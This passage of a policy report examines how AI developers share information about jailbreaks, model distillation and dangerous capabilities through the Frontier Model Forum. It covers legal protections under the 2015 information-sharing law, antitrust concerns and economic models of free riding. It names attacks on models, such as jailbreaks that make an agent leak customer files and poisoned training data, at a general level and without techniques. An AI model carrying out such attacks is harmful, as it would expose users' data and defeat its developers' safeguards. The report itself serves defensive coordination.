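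There is some outside evidence that members use the channel. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

### What the Forum has not disclosed

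The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications about the agreement: the 2025 announcement, the February update and the May issue brief. None of them includes the agreement's text, the number of items shared, the companies that contributed them, or the time an item took to reach other members. An outsider can't tell whether members exchange jailbreaks every day or sent one another a few large files in the first year.

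It is also unclear whether members ever have a duty to share. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary and describes it as enabling companies to share, so a member can probably withhold a jailbreak it finds without breaking the agreement. But some agreements are voluntary to join and still impose duties on members, and only the text would show whether this one does.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, noticed the same problem when it reviewed how developers report and respond to incidents. It credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with signing the agreement, but said of each that "details on implementation and use are unclear." Its review relied on the 2025 announcement. The list of nine permitted uses has since partly clarified use, but there is still little information about implementation.

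The Forum keeps both the scope and the audience small. It argues in the May brief that a broad mandate can fail in two ways. Participants may receive so much information, with so little context, that they miss what matters, or an important item may not reach anyone who can act on it because no one is assigned to receive it. With a few defined categories, each company can assign the right team, and that team has a reason to keep taking part if most of what it receives is useful.

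The argument for confidentiality is partly about trust, because the Forum expects companies to stop sharing if they fear that it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would also help attackers before every developer had fixed them. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this concern. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

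These are good reasons to keep the jailbreaks secret, and perhaps the names of the companies that report them, but they don't explain why the Forum has not published totals. It could state how many items members shared in each category, how many of the six members contributed, and how long the typical item took to arrive. With only six members, a breakdown by company might embarrass whichever one reported the most flaws, but a total would not. The agreement's text might be more sensitive if it described security procedures, though the Forum could remove those passages. Publishing the rest would help other developers decide whether to join.

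### Plans to include other companies and governments

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to test voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also aimed to create further channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". In May it said it was working to extend the sharing arrangement to more companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

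Neither expansion appears to have happened by early December 2026. The Forum has not publicly named an outside company that takes part, and there is no public sign of a channel between the Forum and a government. Several members share information with CAISI, but each does so under its own arrangement with the government. The Forum discloses little about the existing exchange, so it could be running a pilot without announcing it.

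A pilot for non-members would avoid some of the demands of full membership. According to a June 2025 copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for managing the risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release. They must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can trail the leaders by most of a year and still meet the technical requirement.

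Some developers outside the Forum could probably meet that standard, so the agreement does not cover part of the industry it is meant to protect. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies. Such companies may not want to join the Forum, but membership is currently their only public route into the exchange.

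Forum members Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create an AI safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Forum both sets standards and shares information about threats, so the new body could compete with it for the companies' money and staff.

### How the Forum differs from an ISAC

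Like most ISACs, the Forum is a non-profit that its members fund and govern. The differences lie mostly in the work they do.

Sharing threat information is an ISAC's main job, but it is one of three for the Forum, which also identifies good safety practices and supports research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) has separate sections on biological risk, cyber risk and safety frameworks, and Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. An advantage of this breadth is that the researchers who study a new kind of jailbreak can turn it into a test that the whole industry uses, as the Forum has tried to do with dual-use prompts.

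The Forum has described its legal and technical systems for exchanging information, but unlike most ISACs, it has not mentioned a team that analyzes each item or watches for threats overnight. The members' own staff probably do most of that work. They are among the people best qualified to study attacks on models, so the Forum may not need many analysts to explain a jailbreak to them. But if three members each report a few odd accounts, only someone who sees all three reports, such as a central analyst, will notice that the accounts belong to the same group. Members could make that connection themselves if they all received every item, but the Forum hasn't said whether they do. A lack of overnight monitoring would matter more when an intruder is copying model weights than when a jailbreak will take weeks to fix.

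The Forum is not very independent of the companies it serves. Their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director. When the Forum launched in July 2023, its founders promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the operating board. ISACs answer to their members too, but an ISAC with hundreds of members can survive the departure of a company that dislikes a warning, while the Forum would lose a sixth of its membership.

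This dependence probably does little harm to the private exchange, since the companies want accurate information about attacks on their models. It is a greater problem for outsiders who want to know how well the exchange works. An independent reviewer with access to the records could check the Forum's claims without publishing any jailbreaks, but the members would have to agree to grant that access.

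## The legal protections that sharing depends on

When a developer's analysts want to send other companies details of suspicious accounts, a lawyer usually reviews the file first. The recipients are competitors, so someone could call the exchange collusion. Customers could sue over prompts the company read and passed on. If an agency gets a copy, a journalist or a rival can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and a regulator may treat it as evidence of weak security. The file may also reveal trade secrets, such as how the company detects misuse.

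The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) deals with each of these fears, but only for certain kinds of information. Congress wrote it with network intrusions in mind, and it has lapsed twice since September 2025.

### What the 2015 law protects

The legal protections start with two permissions in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. A company may monitor its own systems, and the information stored on or passing through them, for cybersecurity purposes. It may also exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies and with the government. Both permissions apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law."

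That phrase matters because other statutes restrict what companies can do with their customers' communications. The federal Wiretap Act limits interception, the Stored Communications Act limits disclosure, and some states have stricter rules. How these laws apply to conversations with an AI model is unsettled. If a company's lawyers can rely on the 2015 law, its analysts can send a warning without waiting for them to resolve that question. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the phrase, along with the law's power to override state rules, as critical to companies' confidence.

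The rest of the law addresses the lawyer's fears more directly.

| Fear | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust claims | Companies that exchange indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat do not violate antitrust law | The law does not permit exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Lawsuits over monitoring or disclosure | Courts must dismiss claims over monitoring and sharing that follow the law | The company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat |
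| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local disclosure laws do not reach the shared information | Only indicators and defensive measures qualify |
| Use by regulators | Agencies may not use the information to regulate or punish lawful activity | They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Loss of trade secrets | A company that shares with the government keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege | The company must mark the information if it wants the government to treat it as proprietary |

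The law also requires a recipient to obey any lawful restriction that the sender puts on an indicator. This gives the Forum's list of nine permitted uses some legal backing beyond the members' contract, at least for information that counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. However, sharing information does not give a company a legal right to receive any in return.

A company that shares information with the government generally has to use DHS's channel to be immune from lawsuits over the sharing. A developer that takes its findings straight to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, may therefore be protected from public-records requests but not from a customer's lawsuit. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, raises the same question because the Treasury runs it. The president can designate another civilian department's channel, and designating the Treasury's would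 solve the problem for Gold Eagle. These are readings of the statute's text, and no court or agency has publicly confirmed them for CAISI or Gold Eagle.

### Which AI threat information qualifies

The legal protections depend on the definitions of "cyber threat indicator" and "defensive measure", which the U.S. Code places in a separate section on cybersecurity terms. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as malicious probing of a network, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, the means by which attackers control infected machines, or the harm an incident caused. Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat also counts, unless another law forbids disclosing it. A defensive measure is an action, device, signature or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.

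A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or its information. An action that "solely" breaks a consumer term of service or licensing agreement does not count.

An attacker's internet address easily fits the definitions. In 2016 guidance, DHS and the Justice Department gave a similar example, an address that has been probing a company's web server. If hackers try to reach the computers that hold model weights, the developer will mostly want to share addresses, file fingerprints and the software flaw they used, all of which Congress plainly had in mind. No court or agency has publicly said how the definitions apply to the rest of what Forum members exchange, so the conclusions below are untested.

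Under the law, a security control protects a computer system and its information, so not every jailbreak prompt clearly counts as a method of defeating one. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files probably does, because the safeguard it defeats was protecting information. A prompt that only makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because the system keeps working and nobody's data leaks. The developer could argue that forcing a model to do what its owner has forbidden damages the system's integrity. A judge might accept that, or might decide that Congress was thinking of computers rather than of what a chatbot will discuss. Evidence that someone has corrupted a model's training data, which the Forum also classes as a vulnerability, is an easier case because corruption harms the integrity of stored information.

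A pattern of distillation accounts is even harder to fit into the law, because of the exclusion for terms-of-service violations. The Hindustan Times described the Forum members' work as detecting distillation attempts that violate their terms of service, which is close to the wording of the exclusion. The developer can answer that the exclusion mentions only consumer terms, and a business that buys access to a model usually signs commercial ones. It can also argue that if the rival used false identities or stolen payment cards, it did more than break its contract.

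Even then, the developer has to show harm to a system or its information. The rival received only answers that the model gives to any customer, so the developer would have to argue that thousands of answers together expose something confidential about the model. The file is also mostly customers' account details, and the law's antitrust exemption does not cover customer lists. A few dozen accounts with evidence of coordination probably don't count as a customer list, but a large table of heavy users might.

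Dangerous-capability findings fit these legal protections worst. When a developer learns that its new model can complete a stage of a cyberattack, no attack has occurred. A specific software flaw that the model found during the test qualifies as a vulnerability, but the general finding about the model's capability probably does not. A finding about biological weapons has even less to do with information systems. Information about what an unreleased model can do also comes close to "future competitive planning," which the antitrust exemption also excludes.

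The companies could try sharing defenses instead of information about threats. A filter that catches a jailbreak, or a rule that flags linked accounts, might qualify as a defensive measure. But a defensive measure has to address a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability, so the same questions arise about what counts as either. The definition also excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system without consent, which could rule out a method for sabotaging a rival that copies a developer's model.

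Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the law would "absolutely" benefit from an update that included distillation attacks. He seems right, because although a developer with a good lawyer can argue that the existing definitions cover most jailbreaks and many distillation cases, a definition that plainly includes them would be more useful to analysts who need to send a warning the same day.

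### Antitrust and export control outside the law

Ordinary antitrust law applies to information that falls outside the definitions, but sharing it is not automatically illegal. In April 2014, before Congress passed the law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or production plans. They said they would consider an exchange's purpose, content and likely effect on competition.

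The statement still helps developers share jailbreaks, which are technical and reveal little about prices. It helps less with capability findings, because an unreleased model's abilities are commercially sensitive. It does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. They asked the public for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared. A group of companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, according to an article on AI security collaboration in Just Security, a legal and policy journal. That would suit a permanent arrangement like the Forum agreement,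 but it is too slow for companies that have just discovered a new kind of attack.

This uncertainty seems to have done the most harm in the case of distillation. A separate Just Security article cited an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the companies were sharing only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. The White House science office has since promised to help companies coordinate against distillation campaigns. The promise may reassure companies about the administration's attitude, but it does not change the law that a court would apply. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, also wanted measures against distillation to focus on steps that help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence. Clear permission to share account patterns would do this, since the same patterns can expose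 state hackers who use a model to write malware.

Companies have an interest in describing antitrust law as an obstacle, because an exemption would benefit them even if they didn't need it. No enforcer is publicly known to have brought a case over sharing threat indicators. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than calls for an antitrust waiver suggest.

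Much of that debate concerns a different kind of cooperation, in which rivals agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, discusses whether they may do so. Such an agreement can look like a restriction of output, a classic antitrust violation, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) found that existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect it. Sharing jailbreaks is much easier to defend because it doesn't restrict anyone's output.

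Threat sharing could still become evidence in a lawsuit about other kinds of coordination. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post credited to ChatGPT, describes a suit from September 18, 2026 that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of conspiring to slow development. Lawyers in such a case could demand the companies' messages to one another. Even if every exchange of jailbreaks was lawful, messages about unreleased models might help a plaintiff argue that the companies had coordinated on other things. A cautious lawyer would keep the threat-sharing channel separate from any discussion of release dates.

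Besides antitrust law, Meserole wanted the government to clarify export control. American export rules restrict the transfer of certain technical information to foreigners, even within the United States, and frontier developers employ researchers from many countries. Sharing an address or a file fingerprint is unlikely to raise export issues, but sharing a detailed account of how a model solved a weapons design problem might. The 2015 law's "notwithstanding" phrase may override export rules for threat indicators, though this reading is also untested. It would not cover a capability finding that falls outside the definition of a threat indicator.

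### Expiry and renewal since 2025

The law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. Since then, Congress has renewed it only for months at a time, in bills that fund the government.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original term ends, and the law lapses during a government shutdown |
| November 2025 | A funding bill revives it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It lapses again for several days |
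| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signs an extension to September 30, retroactive to the original expiry |
| September 2, 2026 | He signs a stopgap that moves the expiry to December 11 |

The law faces little opposition. The Senate passed the latest stopgap by 90 to 6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026), and the House passed it by 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has been the obstacle to a longer renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035, and he blamed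 Paul for blocking any long-term extension. He has also accused Paul of confusing the law with CISA, the agency with the same initials.

Supporters have tried to bypass the committee through the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the law through 2035. It would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures, and require the government to keep the ability to exchange indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk (2026). MeriTalk's description mentions no change to the definition of a threat indicator. If the bill leaves that definition as it is, whether it covers jailbreaks and distillation could remain unclear for another nine years.

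This is a reason to prefer Daniel's suggestion that Congress extend the current text for a medium term and use the time to rewrite it for AI. A deadline would push lawmakers to revisit the definitions, whereas a ten-year extension would remove most of that pressure. But a shorter renewal would also risk repeating the past year, in which Congress kept postponing the argument. For a company deciding whether to hire people and build systems for sharing, nine years of the existing protections may be worth more than the promise of better ones.

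The House passed its defense bill by only 216 to 212 on July 22, Riley reported, and the Senate has not passed a version. In early December, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that key lawmakers feared the bill could fail for the first time in decades because of divisions over the war with Iran and spending of more than $1 trillion. Negotiators were considering attaching it to the next stopgap spending bill, although some lawmakers in charge of spending opposed this. Both bills were still pending on December 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

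If the two pass together with section 1706 intact, the law would be secure until 2035. If only a stopgap passes, the law would continue only if Congress included it again, as it has before, and then probably until early 2027. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported that Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House spending committee, wanted a stopgap that ran to February. If neither passes by December 11, the law lapses for a third time. The Rio Times noted that the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by December 12 at 17.5%.

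Any bill that doesn't pass this year has to start again in January, but a long-term renewal should then be easier. Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, so Paul will lose the committee chair. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsors one of Peters's ten-year bills. Paul could still slow a bill on the Senate floor.

### What changed when the law lapsed

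The lapses offer a rough test of how much sharing depends on the law. The longer one lasted about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) concluded that its effect on sharing appeared limited. Daniel, whose organization's members share constantly, told Roll Call a year after the original expiry that he hadn't seen "too much change," but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged some organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

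That possible effect on newcomers matters more for AI than whether established members keep sharing. Companies that have exchanged indicators for years already have contracts, habits and lawyers who approved the practice long ago. A frontier developer outside the Forum, or a utility thinking of joining an AI-ISAC, would be asking its lawyers to approve sharing for the first time.

The lapse also lasted only six weeks, and companies could expect Congress to restore the protections, which it did retroactively. Lawsuits over disclosure may take years to arrive, so the absence of a crisis that autumn is weak evidence about the legal risk. Daniel said that CISA had been sending fewer alerts and that NIST had begun adding context to only some software vulnerabilities, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. Even a sharp fall in sharing would have been hard to attribute to the lapse rather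 than to those cuts. The Forum publishes no figures, so there is no evidence either way about whether the lapse affected sharing there.

Several industry associations reached the opposite conclusion about Gold Eagle in a July letter to House leaders, quoted by Federal News Network. They wrote that the clearinghouse "depends on the protections CISA 2015 provides" and would be at risk without them, and they attributed this view to the administration. The associations were lobbying for an extension of those protections. Neither lapse tested the claim, because Gold Eagle began only that month.

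Gold Eagle, though, could need the law more than the Cyber Threat Alliance does. Companies that share with one another can replace several of the law's protections with a contract that keeps information confidential and restricts its use. A contract cannot remove the public's right to request government records, and a contract with one agency may not bind another. Without the law, an agency could often still withhold confidential business information, but a company would be less sure of this before handing over a list of unpatched flaws. A lapse should therefore hurt an AI-ISAC run by DHS more than the Forum's private exchange. It would make little difference to capability findings, which the law probably never protected.

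### Meetings with officials

The 2015 law covers pieces of information such as threat indicators. Executives and officials also need to discuss questions like which systems are weakest or how companies should respond to a foreign attack, and those discussions may not include any threat indicators. For almost two decades, companies held them under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the 2006 DHS framework that ANCHOR-CI later replaced.

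CIPAC's legal value came mainly from its exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under that act, an agency that sets up or uses a group of outsiders for collective advice generally has to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and make the records available. The Homeland Security Act lets the DHS secretary exempt a committee from those rules. The exemption let a bank and a power company discuss a shared weakness with officials without making the details available to attackers. Antitrust law still applied, although a government-run meeting with a fixed agenda left less room for talk about prices.

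DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. Companies could still share indicators under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and speak to officials one at a time, but group discussions that led to joint advice became legally riskier. When the AI Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC four months later, the government's usual forum for such discussions no longer existed.

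ANCHOR-CI restored the councils but, according to Health-ISAC, not the liability protections. The councils may still be able to hold closed meetings. ANCHOR-CI has a two-year term, which is also the limit the Homeland Security Act sets for committees that the secretary can exempt from open-meeting rules. DHS may therefore have used that power again, but this is an inference from the matching two-year periods.

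An AI-ISAC that only passed indicators among its members would hardly need ANCHOR-CI, but if its members also advised DHS together, for example on which attacks the government should investigate first, they would need an exemption from the open-meeting rules. AI developers have no official sector of their own, but they could ask to join the councils through the information technology sector. If Health-ISAC is right about the charter, companies that mainly want protection for candid talk would gain less from joining than they would have under CIPAC.

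## Who joins sharing bodies and who contributes

Legal protection makes sharing safer for a company but doesn't give it a reason to share. A company joins a sharing body if it expects the information it receives to be worth the dues and the staff time. Unless the body has some way of responding to members that send nothing, a company that has joined can read the other members' reports without contributing any, which economists call free riding. A long membership list is therefore weak evidence that members share.

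### Why a member might withhold

Suppose two firms can each send the other one report per round. Receiving a report adds 3 to a firm's payoff because it may stop an attack. Sending one subtracts 2 because of the staff time, legal review and exposure involved. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows one firm's payoff for a single round.

| | The other firm contributes | The other firm withholds |
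|---|---|---|
| **The firm contributes** | 1 | −2 |
| **The firm withholds** | 3 | 0 |

A firm does better by 2 if it withholds than if it shares, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had shared.

Repetition can change this. Suppose the exchange has no fixed end, and a firm that withholds is cut off for good. Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on the next round relative to the current one, from 0 (it ignores the future) to 1 (it values both equally). A firm that always shares gets 1 + *w* + *w*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*). A firm that withholds gets 3 once and nothing afterward. Sharing is at least as good if 1/(1 − *w*) is at least 3, so *w* must be at least 2/3. A firm that expects to be out of the business next year, or that judges its security staff on this quarter's costs, might not meet that condition.

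The required weight also depends on how fast the other firm notices withholding. It rises to about 0.82 if a firm can withhold for two rounds before losing access, and to about 0.90 if it can withhold for four. Withholding is hard to spot because a silent member may have had nothing to report.

A firm that withholds reports has more to lose in a larger group. In a group of six, a firm still spends 2 to write one report for everyone, but it receives five reports worth 15 in total. If it withholds its report, it saves 2 once and then loses a net 13 in every later round, so a weight of only 2/15, or about 0.13, is enough to sustain sharing. This assumes that all five of the others cut the firm off and that their reports don't overlap. If all five send the same jailbreak, their reports together are worth little more than a single report, and the required weight rises back toward 2/3.

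### Two economic models of sharing

In the example, firms withhold because writing a report is costly. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that firms can have a reason to withhold even when sharing costs nothing.

In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security. Firm 1 spends *x*₁ and gives firm 2 a portion θ₁ of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Firm 2 does the same with *x*₂ and θ₂. The probability *P* of a breach at firm 1 falls with its own spending and with θ₂*x*₂, the part of firm 2's spending that firm 1 benefits from through sharing. Firm 1 chooses *x*₁ to minimize its expected total cost, *P*(*x*₁, θ₂*x*₂)*L*₁ + *x*₁, where *L*₁ is the loss from a breach.

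Gordon and colleagues first assume that a sharing body can make each firm share a fixed portion of its security information. In the simplest version of the model, what a partner learns and shares from a dollar of security spending protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $10 million alone and each shares half of what it learns, each cuts its spending to about $6.7 million. Its partner's information is worth another $3.3 million, so it has the same protection for a third less money. In the more general version, sharing still lowers both firms' total costs, but security can improve or worsen, because a firm may cut its budget by more than the shared information makes up for.

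When each firm chooses how much to share, firm 1 raises its own costs by sharing. The more it shares, the less firm 2 needs to spend on security, and the less firm 2 then has available to share in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is no sharing. However, their equations strictly rule out only mutual sharing, because a firm that receives nothing from its partner loses nothing by sharing with it. As evidence that real firms behave this way, they cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% said it notified no one. ISACs were only a few years old at the time, and many respondents probably didn't belong to one.

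Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding competition for customers. In their model, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices. Sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. They cite Next Generation Software Services, a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, in January 2003. It had accused CERT of passing the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

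Sharing also has a benefit in this model, because customers feel safer buying from a firm that learns from its competitor's experience. When firm 1 shares, demand for firm 2's product grows. Firm 2 raises its price, and firm 1 can then raise its own without losing as many customers. The firms gain more from this when customers can switch easily between the two products, so close competitors share more than distant ones. Larger firms also share more. Part of the firms' gain comes from customers paying higher prices, which could raise antitrust concerns, but Gal-Or and Ghose still find that the firms share less than would be best for society.

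Their result depends on the sign of one effect. If sharing by one firm reduced demand for the other's product, neither would share anything.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

Both models have two firms, but the Frontier Model Forum has six members, and they exchange several kinds of information. Whether the pessimistic or the hopeful result applies to them depends mostly on three questions.

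One question is whether a developer that receives reports spends less on finding problems itself. A company that gets a steady supply of hostile internet addresses might well buy fewer of them elsewhere. But a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks has to test each one on its own models, and may discover variants as it does. If shared information makes the recipient's own work more productive, Gordon and colleagues' argument reverses. The recipient spends more and has more to pass back, so sharing lowers the sender's costs. Gordon and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and they may be right about ordinary breaches. For jailbreaks it seems quite plausible, though no developer has published figures that would settle it.

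A developer's willingness to share also depends on whether it gains when a rival is attacked. Gordon and colleagues assume that it doesn't, but acknowledge that a firm that did gain would have a further reason to withhold information. For AI developers, this depends on the attack. If a state steals one company's model weights, or a rival copies its model through distillation, all six face a new competitor that didn't pay for the research, so each has a selfish reason to help the others prevent it. If a widely reported jailbreak embarrasses one company, some of its customers may move to the other five. In the two-firm example, if a firm loses sales worth 1 whenever its report helps a rival, it gains nothing even from mutual sharing. The shared interest in preventing distillation may partly explain why it is the one subject on which a member has publicly confirmed using the Forum's channel,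 despite the legal doubts about it.

Many businesses can switch from one developer's model to another's fairly easily, which matches the close substitutes in Gal-Or and Ghose's analysis. But the firms in that analysis benefit only if customers know about the sharing and feel reassured by it. A bank's security team might ask a developer whether it belongs to the Forum, but a person choosing a chatbot has probably never heard of it. The Forum's secrecy about results further weakens this reassurance. Developers also compete on what their models can do, not only on price. The finding that close competitors share more is therefore only modest support for optimism about the Forum.

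The six companies also differ in security experience. Amazon, Google and Microsoft defended large cloud businesses long before they had frontier models to protect, and their security teams see attacks on customers around the world. A member with a strong team may contribute the most while learning the least from the others. Suppose each other firm's reports are worth 1 to it, and writing its own takes effort equal to 2. It would then lose from every two-way exchange, however much it valued future exchanges. It might still gain in a group of six, where the other five firms' reports are worth 5 in total. Some members also have a financial reason to share, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and they would lose money if a rival they had invested in suffered a serious theft.

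On balance, the Forum's size and permanence favor reciprocity, because its members' security teams can get to know one another and each company expects to need the others' help again. Commercial rivalry probably skews what they share more than it stops them from sharing. I expect them to share plenty of attackers' addresses and jailbreaks that work on everyone's models, but much less about a flaw in one company's flagship product.

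### A Swiss center and a volunteer community

Field evidence on who contributes is scarce because sharing bodies rarely let outsiders see their records. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) instead surveyed the closed user group of Switzerland's national ISAC, whose 424 members were senior managers responsible for cybersecurity at infrastructure companies and public bodies. Members had to pass background checks, but sharing was voluntary. A member who saw a useful warning on the message board could post a comment and then meet the person who had posted the warning to discuss the details. Between October and December 2017, 262 members (62%) responded to the survey.

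The surveyed members rated sharing as useful but reported doing less of it. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 4.10 with statements that sharing is useful, but only 2.68, just below neutral, with statements that they often shared their own knowledge. Their average answer on how often they commented on other members' information fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

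Mermoud and colleagues then used the 188 sufficiently complete responses to look for what distinguished the active members. Members who expected others to help them in return shared more often and commented more. Members who found sharing slow or laborious shared and commented less. Those who hoped for a bonus, higher pay or job security reported sharing more often, but they didn't comment significantly more. Hoping for a better reputation among members made no measurable difference to sharing or commenting.

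These findings are associations from one survey of one center's members, who described their own behavior. Busy people may share less because sharing takes time, or people who don't want to share may say they are busy. The members who ignored the survey may also have been the least active. Still, the findings suggest that a sharing body should make contributing quick and ensure contributors get answers before it spends effort on awards or rankings.

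*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a much larger and looser group that expected nothing in return from its members. A security specialist started it on Slack in March 2020. Anyone could join, and anyone could use its list of malicious web domains for free. The coalition had 1,500 members within a week and more than 4,000 after three months.

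By July 2020, the organizers had admitted 738 users to the closed group where members submitted threat indicators. Only 47 of them, about 6% of the group and little more than 1% of the whole community, submitted any. Ten people made 90% of the contributions. Some other members helped in other ways, such as posting in Slack or checking other people's submissions. But Slack activity peaked less than two weeks after the launch, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day.

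The ten were not necessarily the most useful members either. The two most prolific submitted domains on a fixed schedule, drawing on public records of newly registered sites. Security companies supplied most of the published list. About 5% of the group's domains got onto it, making up only 1.23% of the list. One reason was the coalition's main filter, which automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten security scanners had flagged it, so a volunteer who found something new was likely to see it rejected.

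The coalition did add new information within its specialty. Bouwman and colleagues found that existing defenses had caught 58.4% of all the domains on its list by the time they were listed, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. This is encouraging for a group that deals only with attacks on AI, since general security companies may overlook those attacks.

Frontier developers have far more at stake than the coalition's volunteers, and a company that contributes nothing is easier to notice in a group of six than in one of 4,000. An AI-ISAC serving every infrastructure sector would be closer to the coalition, with thousands of possible members, most of which would join to receive warnings. It could still work if a few members see most of the attacks and keep reporting them. But the center would then depend on perhaps a dozen organizations, and it should identify them before it counts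 its members.

### Fees at the MS-ISAC

The terms of joining a sharing body can change quickly, as they did at the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. In 2010, DHS made it the main source of monitoring, threat intelligence and incident support for these governments. In a letter of May 7, 2026, published by Senate Democrats (2026), their leader Charles Schumer told DHS that it had suspended the center's congressionally mandated funding the year before, intending to move to a "new model". The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs the MS-ISAC, now charges for membership. According to a notice with CIS's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026), the change dates from June 23, 2025, and older references to free services no longer apply.

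Schumer criticized the cut, arguing that it came at an especially bad time because AI was about to make attacks on local governments easier. His letter and the CIS notice show that the price rose, but neither gives the number of members before or after the change, so they don't show how many governments left.

A membership count would measure only part of the loss. A small town with no security staff probably wrote few reports, but if the center was monitoring the town's network, the town still contributed, because an attack there could warn everyone else. The towns least able to pay may also be the easiest for attackers to enter. An AI-ISAC that used federal money to admit small water utilities could lose them in the same way.

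### Developers outside the Forum

For AI developers, the dues are probably a smaller obstacle than the Forum's other conditions. Only six developers are members, which leaves out xAI, the French company Mistral, newer American labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, and all the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Not all of them would meet the Forum's definition of a frontier developer.

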